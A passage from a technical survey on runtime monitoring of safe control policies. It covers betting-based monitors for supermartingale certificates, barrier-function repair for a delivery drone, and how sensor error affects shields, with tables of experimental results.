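A condition on averages takes far longer to refute, because a single rise in a supermartingale certificate may be due to chance. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses a betting test like the one for repeated inspection in the previous section. At each step, the monitor bets that the certificate will fall by less than the required average. It starts with €1 and raises an alarm if it reaches €20, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

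They altered several systems after certifying them and ran each 50 times. The table shows results for a monitor that gives more weight to earlier observations from nearby states:

| Change to the system | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | no alarm |
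| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 16 | fewer than half detected |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 2,264 |

Two simpler monitors, which ignore where the system is, never detected the heating losses, because the certificate failed only in some regions and the good steps elsewhere hid the bad ones. On neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues, the location-based monitor raised an alarm in 43% of altered runs and the other two in about 11%.

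Their theory explains the long delays. If the bets gain 10% of the stake on average, about 4,800 observations are enough for a 95% chance of an alarm, and halving the gain quadruples this number. Such a monitor suits a heating system that runs for months, but it would be useless on the line, where runs last a few steps. An alarm also doesn't mean the system is in danger, since a policy may be safe even when its certificate is invalid.

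### Repairing the policy and its certificate

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024; published at a 2025 conference) uses violations as training data. The method covers deterministic systems with unknown dynamics. It pairs the policy with a neural barrier function, which should stay nonnegative along any run from a permitted start. A monitor records each state where the system is unsafe or a barrier condition fails, and the method retrains the policy and the barrier function on these states. To check the condition on how the barrier changes over time, the monitor needs only one further observation, taken 0.1 seconds later in the paper's experiments.

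They tested it on a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others:

| | Time outside the unsafe set | Time during which the condition on change holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Retrained only on unsafe states | 96.61% | not measured |
| Retrained on barrier violations too | 99.13% | 90.66% |

Barrier violations are useful because they can appear before a collision. But the repaired drone still spent about one second of each two-minute run in the unsafe set, and the barrier condition failed 9% of the time. The repaired barrier function therefore does not prove the drone safe, and Yu and colleagues state that the method offers no guarantee.

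A second monitor estimates the time left until a collision or barrier violation. In the paper's example runs, it predicted a negative barrier value before it predicted a collision. The paper does not bound the monitor's rates of false warnings or missed dangers. Retraining on its warnings produced similar safety rates, between 98.67% and 99.09%.

### When the state is an estimate

Nearly all of these methods assume that the shield or monitor has access to the true state. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real vehicle has to estimate such quantities from cameras and other sensors.

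The shield can allow for measurement error if the error has a known bound. If a camera measures the position on the line to within e, the shield must keep the measured position plus the action within 0.95 − e, which is 0.85 for e = 0.1. The error also affects the learned policy, which halves the measured position instead of the true one. This adds at most 0.5e to the noise. At e = 0.05, the total disturbance can reach 0.075, and the proof that every run arrives no longer holds, although the policy is still safe. The controller may also stop too early, when it measures 0.15 but the point is at 0.2.

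The step-wise checks that Marzari and colleagues describe can also allow for a bounded sensor error, because they cover a whole region of inputs around a state. Small changes to each pixel of a camera image are easy to describe as a region, but fog, glare or an unfamiliar obstacle is harder to describe this way.

An error bound for a camera therefore usually comes from test images and holds only with some probability. Even if errors are rare, the chance of at least one grows over a long run. Bad frames also tend to cluster, because a condition such as fog persists from one frame to the next.

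Monitoring may not reveal a constant measurement error. If the camera always places the point 0.1 too far to the left, the shield lets the true position reach 1.05 before noise, well inside the unsafe set. But the offset cancels out when the monitor subtracts one measured position from the next, so the computed noise looks normal. To detect the error, the system needs a reference that does not share the offset, such as a fixed marker at a known position.
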